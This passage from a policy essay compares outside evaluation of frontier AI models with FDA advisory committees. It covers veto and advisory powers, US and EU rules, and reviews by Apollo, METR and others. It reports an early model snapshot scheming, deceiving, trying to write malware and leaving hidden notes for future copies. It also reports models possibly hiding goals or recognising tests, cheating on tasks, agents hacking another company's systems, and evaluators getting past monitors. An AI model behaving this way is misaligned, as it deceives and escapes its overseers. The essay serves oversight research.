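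The comparison would be weak even if the pattern were neat, because the figures measure different things. A transport recommendation may be counted as a success after a decade, while some FDA studies count only what happens within a year. An energy secretary can accept part of a recommendation, but a drug is either on the market or not. It is also much easier for the Commission to follow an opinion about another company's drug than for the Department of Energy to rebuild its own plant.

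Advisers also adapt to their powers. A board that has to rely on persuasion may recommend only what it expects recipients to accept, which raises its acceptance rate without making it more influential. A body with a veto may never need to use it, because companies fix the problems it would object to before they apply. Legislatures choose which advisers get strong powers, and they may pick those whom deciders already trust or those whom deciders have been ignoring.

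A better test would follow one adviser before and after its powers changed. The court cases on air pollution offer a little evidence of this kind. The EPA rejected advice in both cases despite its duty to explain, but that duty forced it to reconsider a limit it had defended poorly. A duty to respond can therefore improve some decisions without much changing the overall agreement rate.

### Where current AI rules fall

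Most AI rules are at the advisory end of the scale. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. The evaluations are still consultative and depend on the companies' agreement. Executive Order 14409, which created a classified government assessment, also took a voluntary approach, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

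California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve any, but it allows penalties if a developer breaks its own framework, so a company that promises outside testing in its framework makes that testing closer to compulsory.

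The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires more of its signatories, who must, as Charnock and colleagues note, ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The latter must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but consultation is compulsory for those that sign. The European Commission has the power to stop a model, since under the AI Act it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one and can fine a developer that refuses.

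Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Because the audits are annual rather than tied to releases, a developer could have a clean audit in March and launch a dangerous model in June.

The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), also calls for an outside auditor. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the auditor is to assess whether each company's internal controls are working, and a committee of the company's board is to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the steps will later be made law.

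In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors will start work before the companies have to finish the standards, which could be useful if the auditors get a say in them. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. The accord does not require anyone to delay a launch because of what an auditor finds.

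### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, putting the burden of acting on the developer. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the government's voluntary evaluations already have more force than their legal status suggests, perhaps because few companies want to launch a model over the objections of an administration they depend on.

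Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. In a July version, written with Representative Jay Obernolte, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee private evaluators called "independent verification organizations" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines their assessments as reviews of a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring, so they would mainly judge the company and not a particular release. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says the audits would be annual. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating an emergency order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million.

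Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is still a discussion draft, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

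Congress has also considered earlier designs. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models, with steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would ban state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three current proposals instead leave stronger state laws in place.

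| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Compulsory yearly audit of compliance | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, supports compliance with the AI Act | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions | The developer, or the European Commission under the AI Act |
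| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditor of internal controls | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Licensed private organisations | The government, by acting against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Licensed private organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, by blocking a release |

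### A duty to be tested and a duty to obey

Requiring testing doesn't by itself settle whether a dangerous model can go on sale. Many countries require yearly car inspections, and the result is binding because drivers can't legally use a car that fails. New York restaurants also have to let the health inspector in and post the grade in their window, but the grade isn't binding in itself, and a restaurant can stay open with a C.

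The AI laws now in force resemble restaurant inspections, except that developers often don't have to publish the results. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't make release depend on the audit's result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have made deployment conditional on compliance with its testing programme, but compliance mainly meant taking part, so a developer could have complied even with a very poor score.

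A duty to be tested is still valuable because it stops developers from avoiding unwelcome advice by never asking for it, which was the main weakness of the FDA's system. It also produces findings that a regulator, a board or a court can act on later. But if outside advice is to determine releases, a second rule is needed about what happens after a bad result.

None of the three proposals in Congress gives that power to a private evaluator. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, licensed organisations would evaluate and officials would decide whether to block. An AI evaluator's position would then be much more like that of an FDA advisory committee, because the company that built the product would no longer make the decision.

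### The case for a veto

A veto is attractive because the developer is judging its own product, often while rivals are about to launch theirs, and the people who decide on the release may own much of its stock. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in other industries. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in a statement published by her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

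Even an honest developer could release models too readily, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a developer that counted only a ninth of the loss would rationally release a model with a 34% chance of being unacceptable. A duty to respond wouldn't change that calculation much, because the developer could comply by explaining why it considered the risk worth taking.

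The same example can show how much a veto might be worth. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator warns about 30 unacceptable ones and 57 acceptable ones. Holding back an acceptable model causes a loss of B, and releasing an unacceptable one causes a loss nine times as large. A developer that ignored every warning would cause losses of 270 B. A veto would stop all 87 models, with a loss of 57 B from holding back the acceptable ones.

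An honest, well-informed developer could do better than the veto. If its staff correctly dismiss 46 of the 57 false alarms and wrongly dismiss only three of the 30 real problems, the loss falls to 38 B. But the outcome is so much worse when a developer ignores warnings that the veto is still the better rule unless developers review them in good faith at least 92% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and it would be risky for a regulator to assume it is that high for every company racing to launch.

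### The case against a veto

That result depends heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator gives many false alarms, giving it a veto can do more harm than ignoring it. AI evaluation is also immature. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

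The table shows this for two evaluators that both catch 60% of unacceptable models. One also issues warnings for 6% of acceptable models, and the other for 30%. As before, a two-week delay for more tests causes a loss of a fifth of B and halves the loss from an unacceptable model. The figures are losses per 1,000 models, in units of B, and count only the models that draw a warning.

| Response to every warning | Accurate evaluator (6% false alarms) | Inaccurate evaluator (30% false alarms) |
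|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 270 | 270 |
| Delay two weeks, then release | 146 | 192 |
| Hold back | 57 | 285 |

Holding back is by far the best response with the accurate evaluator but the worst with the inaccurate one, where the delay is best. So immature tests are a good argument against giving evaluators a veto, but a poor argument against giving them any power at all. They favour suspensive power, at least until someone has measured how often evaluators are wrong.

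Defenders of a veto point out that developers rely on the same immature tests when they decide that a model is safe. A developer therefore can't treat its own confidence as the neutral starting point, but the evaluator's false alarms are still just as harmful.

There are also few evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal system in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could release them once a deadline had passed. It argues that this system would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. Letting CAISI block release until it had finished would solve that problem, but a useful model could then wait for months because a few specialists were busy with another one.

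The institute also doubts that a private industry of assessors is the obvious solution. Since there are roughly five frontier companies to cover, it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on private assessors and had the Government Accountability Office monitor whether the market had enough capacity. Regulators could also keep the queue short by reserving a veto for large jumps in capability and using weaker powers for routine updates.

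A third objection is that nobody elected the evaluators. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff has no public mandate to decide whether hospitals, schools and businesses may use a new technology. This seems decisive against giving a private evaluator the final say over acceptable risk, but it doesn't rule out a government veto. Officials can set the acceptable level of risk, evaluators can estimate whether a model exceeds it, and voters can hold the officials responsible for the standard. A government has its own reasons to want a model released, such as winning a technological race with China, but it is still answerable to the people who would bear the harm, which a developer mostly isn't.

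The strongest objection to a veto is that it may change the advice. An evaluator can be blunt when its "no" only starts a discussion. But if a "no" would cost a company a billion dollars, the company's lawyers will go through every sentence, and the evaluator may write "significant concerns" instead. If a veto led the accurate evaluator to suppress half of its warnings, real and false alike, the cost would rise from 57 B to about 164 B, which is worse than a two-week delay with candid advice.

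Licensing might protect evaluators from some of this pressure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work doesn't hold up in practice. But the threat of losing a licence could give evaluators one more reason to be too cautious, so regulators would have to audit evaluators' refusals as well as their approvals.

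### A split panel

A veto is hardest to design when the evaluators disagree. Suppose three evaluators test a model for the same risk, each is as accurate as the good one in the example, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block a release, they will block about 94% of unacceptable models but also 17% of acceptable ones. If two of the three must agree to block it, they will block 65% of unacceptable models and only 1% of acceptable ones. The choice between these rules matters as much as the choice to have a veto, and it again depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

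Majority voting makes sense only when the evaluators are assessing the same risk. When teams assess different risks, it would be sensible to let each team block deployment over the risk it assesses, provided a majority of its members agree.

Close votes make a veto look arbitrary. One adviser who voted on the drug eteplirsen said he had meant to vote the other way. If a panel with a veto were divided by one vote, a mistake like his could keep a drug from patients or a model from its users.

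Disagreement among evaluators is easier to handle when their powers are weaker. In 2022 most of the EPA's advisory committee favoured an annual limit for fine particles of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. Most members also wanted a tighter daily limit, but a minority would have kept the existing one. In 2024 the agency set the annual limit at 9, within the majority's range, and kept the daily limit unchanged, as the minority preferred. It had to explain both decisions. An AI developer with a duty to respond could do the same. Suspensive power also suits a split panel, since the evaluators can use the delay to run the test that would settle their disagreement.

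### An evaluator who was denied access

Suppose a developer refuses to show an evaluator the model's chain of thought, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model is hiding something. Under optional consultation, the developer loses nothing by refusing. Compulsory consultation isn't much better, because the developer can truthfully report that an evaluation took place.

A duty to respond also fails if it applies only to recommendations, since the evaluator may have too little evidence to make one. Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful extension. They want developers to give evaluators any information they request, or a specific reason for refusing. The developer would then have to justify a refusal even if nobody had yet found anything wrong with the model.

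An evaluator that only had the power to object, and hadn't seen enough of a model, would have to choose between blocking it without evidence that it is dangerous and letting it through without a proper examination. Requiring the evaluator's approval avoids this, because the developer can't launch until the evaluator has seen enough. This gives the developer a strong incentive to open its files. But the evaluator could abuse this power by demanding far more than it needs, and the developer would have little choice but to comply or wait.

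Suspensive power can work here if the review period starts only once evaluators have the required access. If the deadline were fixed, a developer could hand over its files slowly and launch when time ran out. Merger law addresses this tactic by starting the clock when the companies supply what officials asked for. An AI rule could do the same, using a list of required access that both sides agreed on before testing began and a regulator to settle disputes about it. The developer could still withhold a listed item, such as its model's chain of thought, but each day it did so would delay its launch.

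## What AI developers have done with outside advice

American AI developers have so far been free to ignore outside evaluators, so the public record mostly shows what evaluators can achieve by persuasion. That record is short, and its only well-known case of advice against a release is hard to classify.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched on 22 May as its most capable model. Anthropic's system card, the safety testing document released with the model, describes Apollo's findings and the company's response.

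Apollo gave the snapshot tasks in which deceiving people would help it reach its goal. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". It was more proactive about subverting its developers than the earlier models Apollo had studied and sometimes stuck to a lie when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

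Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early snapshots. It believed most of the problem arose because the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets a model up before a conversation starts. In many of its scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, which triggered this flaw. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent such obedience. After further training and more tests of its own, it said it was confident that the final model did not have the same flaw.

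Anthropic never released the snapshot that Apollo advised against releasing, but the advice may not have changed its plans. A snapshot is an intermediate version of a model, and Anthropic would almost certainly have kept training this one anyway. It had also found the flaw independently.

Anthropic had a specific reason to think Apollo's advice no longer applied. It knew roughly what had gone wrong, which makes a repair more believable than if it had only hoped that more training would help. Saying that Anthropic overruled Apollo would be just as misleading, because it implies that the advice still stood.

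The main criticism of Anthropic's handling of the case is that Apollo did not test the final version. The evidence that the repair had worked came from Anthropic, which wanted to launch the model. Apollo had already built its scenarios, so running them again would have taken much less work than the first round, though it would also have needed some new ones in case the model had only learned to resist "at all costs" instructions. If the deception rate had fallen, Anthropic could have launched with the support of its strongest critic. If the rate had stayed high, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or openly overrule the advice.

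The advice also covered use inside the company. Public documents don't show which snapshots Anthropic's staff used for their own work that spring, so outsiders can't check whether the company followed that part of the advice.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, an outside evaluator, began reviewing the report on 20 August, when both models were already on sale, so its advice could not affect either launch.

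METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes fairly generous access to information. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Anthropic also answered follow-up questions and let METR discuss the early Opus 4 snapshot with Apollo. To check the accuracy of the company's answers, METR could interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one such interview by the time it finished the review.

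METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low. Its main objection was that the model might have learned to act on bad goals without writing about them, in which case reading its reasoning would not reveal them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognise tests had not distorted the results. METR considered such hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

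METR's review addressed catastrophic risk, while Apollo's concern was deception. A model can be too weak to cause a catastrophe and still deceive people at a high rate. METR's review is therefore good evidence that releasing Opus 4 was not catastrophic, but weak evidence that Anthropic had fixed the deception.

METR asked Anthropic to keep better records of incidents, to test its monitoring systems on models with planted flaws, and to find ways to put an upper limit on what more capable models could do. It also suggested removing discussions of scheming strategies from training data. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these before publication, so the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new.

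In one exchange, METR asked Anthropic how much training had rewarded or punished what the models wrote in their chains of thought, since such pressure can teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is more direct evidence of outside influence than researchers have for FDA committees, because Anthropic had given its first answer in writing before METR pressed it.

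### The reviews in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR began the review on 11 February 2026, after the model had launched. It read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not available when Anthropic was deciding whether to launch the model.

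METR had two main objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that those tests had missed, including cheating on METR's own tasks. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

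Private information sometimes both reassured and worried METR. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was unusually good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

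METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. The first version of METR's review contains eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. After reading the revised report, METR dropped two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. The eight dropped issues all concerned the report's reasoning or evidence, so dropping them shows only that Anthropic improved the report. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as monitoring nearly all use of the coding agent Claude Code, when Anthropic had been monitoring about 10%. A revised report can't show whether Anthropic made such changes.

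In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different Anthropic report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

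METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they had only the company's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

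The second review, in November, was part of a much deeper assessment for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. In it, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Of METR's disagreements with Anthropic, this one has the most bearing on a decision, because crossing a warning threshold is meant to prompt some action. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

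| Published | Subject | Access | Verdict on Anthropic's conclusion | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, written answers, one formal staff interview | Agreed | The model might hide bad goals by never writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed | Test recognition, and weak evidence of the model's limits |
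| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but because of other evidence | The staff survey |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Agreed | Methodology |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed | Whether models had crossed a warning threshold |

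METR made some of the same criticisms more than once. It raised test recognition in October 2025, and this was its primary disagreement again in March 2026. In the first review, it asked for better ways to establish the limits of a model's abilities, then twice found Anthropic relying on staff surveys. The company often fixed unclear or overstated arguments within days, but the criticisms that called for new experiments tended to recur. Anthropic wasn't necessarily ignoring METR, since experiments take longer than edits and each new model was more capable than the last. Still, the number of issues a company resolves can overstate how much of the advice it has acted on.

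### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI got outside advice on its open-weight model gpt-oss before launching it in August 2025, while the advice could still affect the decision. The timing mattered more than usual because a company can't recall an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using them and train the model further.

OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train gpt-oss to reach "High" biological or hacking ability, as defined in the company's safety framework. Its staff tried to do this themselves and measured how dangerous the resulting versions were. According to OpenAI, outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, spent several weeks examining records of the test runs and details of the training method, then made structured recommendations.

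According to its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from outside reviewers and acted on 11. These included nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent (75%) and two of the other ten (20%). This is roughly what one would hope to see from a developer that took the reviewers' priorities seriously and had limited time, though the urgent recommendations may also have been easier to carry out.

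The most precise count available is that OpenAI acted on 11 recommendations, at least in part, and did not act on 11, because its figures don't include a category for partial adoption. OpenAI says it gave reasons for the ones it declined. The changes it made included replacing an outdated virology test, adding a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and clarifying some of the assumptions in its paper. A reviewer who had asked for an experiment and got a clarification might call that partial adoption or a refusal.

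On 23 October, 11 weeks after the launch, METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. Readers could then compare it with OpenAI's account, but it came too late for anyone outside to object before OpenAI released the weights.

The gpt-oss review is the clearest public example of outside advice changing what an AI developer did before a release, because it led OpenAI to run tests it had not planned. The model still fell below the High level in the improved tests, and OpenAI released it. The 22 recommendations concerned the methods and evaluations, so OpenAI could have rejected them all without going against any advice on whether to release the model.

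### Work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The embedded assessments of 2026 gave evaluators a different kind of influence. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March was meant both to try out embedded assessment and to find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider it a success on both counts, but point out that it involved very few people, lasted a short time and covered a narrow range of the company's activity. The vulnerabilities METR found are therefore a minimum.

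Developers may find advice to fix a demonstrated flaw easier to accept than a judgment about risk. A company can argue for months about whether its alignment tests are sensitive enough, but it has much less to dispute when an outsider has just got past one of its monitors. The evaluator can also check the repair easily by trying the same thing again.

The investigation at OpenAI in July and August was meant instead to explain how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis but told them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had a sensible reason for choosing that week, since many of the key events happened then, but investigators limited to it can't establish whether the agents had behaved similarly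 in June.

Charnock and colleagues note that METR and Redwood could not query the model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for a small team to read in six days, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, they produced a 91-page analysis, released the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

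OpenAI later also let METR and Redwood test its defences. In October, METR reported that one employee from each group had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. That month Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

None of this work was designed to produce advice about a public launch, but it could easily lead to advice about internal use. An evaluator that finds serious gaps in a company's monitoring might recommend that the company restrict its agents until it fixes those gaps. That advice would be much harder for the company to follow than a list of bugs, because restricting the agents would slow its own research.

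### Trying to calculate an AI agreement rate

The FDA studies covered dozens or hundreds of votes. AI has only one well-documented deployment recommendation, in the Claude Opus 4 case, so the AI agreement rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on how one classifies that case.

The FDA studies suggest a rule for classifying the release of Claude Opus 4. Daval and colleagues counted even a late approval after a negative vote as a disagreement, unless a later vote had replaced the first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after negative advice from Apollo, which did not give a second opinion, so by this rule the case is a disagreement. That seems a little unfair to Anthropic, which had changed the model and not just collected new evidence about it.

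A better rule would not help much with only one case. If that case counts as agreement, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying agreement rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Researchers would need about 46 recommendations to estimate a rate near the FDA's 86% to within ten percentage points.

Other kinds of advice provide more cases, but they measure different things.

| What one could count | Result | What it measures |
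|---|---|---|
| Deployment recommendations | 0 of 1, or 1 of 1 | Whether the developer's action matched the advice |
| Outside verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports | 5 of 5 agreed | How often the evaluator agreed with the developer |
| Recommendations on the gpt-oss tests | 11 of 22 acted on | How often OpenAI changed its tests or its paper |
| Issues with the Opus 4.6 report | 8 of 23 dropped | How far Anthropic improved its report |

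Adding up the rows would give a meaningless rate of just under 50%. The five favourable verdicts, which look most like a high agreement rate, show METR agreeing with Anthropic rather than the reverse, because Anthropic had reached its conclusions before METR reviewed them. The verdicts also involve only one evaluator and one developer, and in May METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

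Nobody outside the companies knows how many external evaluations there have been. METR lists many of its own, but other evaluators and government bodies test models, and some of their work is confidential. Even a complete list would contain few recommendations about releases. In its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface and used information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The result was a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, not a recommendation about its release.

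A second difficulty is unpublished advice. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show that evaluators need its approval before publishing, and Anthropic still had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review in October 2026. There is no sign that either company has used such powers to hide a recommendation against a release. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. But a company would have most reason to withhold advice it went against, and even a little selective publication could badly distort the rate.

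Suppose developers have received 20 recommendations against a release and followed ten of them. If all ten they followed become public, but only one of the ten they rejected, outsiders will see 11 cases and calculate that developers followed 91% of the recommendations, when the true rate is 50%.

Even if every recommendation were public, researchers would need to know what each developer had planned before receiving it. In the Opus 4 case, they would need to know when Anthropic had intended to launch, whether it had already scheduled the extra training, and whether it changed anything because of Apollo's advice.

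The METR reviews show that keeping a before-and-after record is practical. In March and May 2026, METR published its original reviews alongside updated versions, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions. A developer could keep the same kind of record of its planned launch date and safeguards.

Such records could accumulate quickly if evaluators were willing to make explicit recommendations. If five developers each asked three evaluators about three major releases in a year, they would receive 45 recommendations, almost as many as the estimate requires. But evaluators testing the same model would tend to agree, so researchers would probably need two or three years of data to reach the same precision.

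## Conflicts of interest among advisers and deciders

AI evaluators may rarely advise against a release partly because they depend on the companies they would be advising. That dependence is a conflict of interest, which exists whenever someone judging a question stands to gain or lose from the answer. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company appears in her court, even if she would rule the same way without them. An adviser's conflict therefore doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

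Money is the most familiar source of conflict, but AI evaluators can have several others.

| Conflict | Example | Likely effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The developer pays for the evaluation and may commission another | Softer |
| Equity | A tester kept shares from an earlier job at the developer | Softer |
| Hope of future work | A tester would like a job at the developer | Softer |
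| Dependence on access | The evaluator needs the developer's unreleased models for its research | Softer, or no advice at all |
| Shared staff and social ties | Testers used to work with the people whose model they are testing | Softer on friends, perhaps harsher on rivals |
| Commitment to a prior view | The evaluator has argued for years that such models are dangerous, or that they are safe | Harsher or softer |

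Most of these conflicts favour the developer, but an evaluator's prior views can bias it the other way. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and its donors presumably give partly because they agree. A long run of reassuring reports might disappoint them. If that pressure were strong, though, METR probably would not have agreed all five times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

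### Financial ties and FDA votes

Researchers have looked for a link between FDA advisers' financial ties and their votes since at least 2006, when Lurie and colleagues published a study of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% of committee members stood aside because of one. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with voting for the drug. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict would have made most margins less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

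Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011, a sample large enough to compare different kinds of tie. Members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had about five times the odds of members without ties. If members without ties voted yes 65% of the time, these two groups would vote yes about 73% and 90% of the time.

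The payments may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies invite doctors who already like their drugs to join their advisory boards. Either way, a yes from someone who would almost certainly have said yes gives the FDA only weak evidence about the drug.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, perhaps because a vote that helps one client hurts another. Working for several developers may not protect an AI evaluator from bias in the same way, because a drug company can gain when a rival's product fails, while AI developers might all prefer an evaluator that is easy to satisfy.

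Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found no link between conflicts and votes on the committee that reviews gastrointestinal drugs. They examined 476 votes at 34 meetings between 1998 and 2018. Members with a tie to the sponsor had 1.18 times the odds of voting yes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes both no effect and Pham-Kanter's 1.49, and the study was too small to distinguish them because only 33 of the votes came from members with such a tie.

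The FDA's rules also changed during those years. Under a 2007 law, the agency limits waivers to members whose expertise a committee needs, and it generally excludes anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. On the gastrointestinal committee, members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and no more than about 10% in any later period. Khan and colleagues found no ties to sponsors from 2006 onwards, so they couldn't test how such ties would affect votes under the current rules. Two other studies they cite, one on cancer drugs and one on all committees, used later data and also found no association. The rules may have removed the ties that mattered most, or too few conflicts may have remained for researchers to detect an effect.

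The rules are much looser about indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation with drug company funding, and at 11% the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that an organisation had no such donors if they couldn't identify any.

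The FDA regards this kind of tie as an "appearance issue", which doesn't require the member to stand aside. It can issue a waiver, but it has never published these waivers, although it does publish those for formal conflicts. Members are supposed to report the ties under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the disclosure form and doesn't explicitly mention organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the representatives voted differently because of their ties.

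The nearest evidence is about members of the public who speak at meetings but don't vote. Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019), in *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, describe a study of 112 appearances by such speakers at 15 meetings on pain and anaesthetic drugs. Speakers who disclosed a conflict had about six times the odds of supporting approval, though the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 29. Most of the conflicts were payments for travel. Paid travel is unlikely to change a patient's opinion of a painkiller, so companies were more probably paying for speakers who already supported the drug.

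### Why conflicts may not affect the disagreement rate

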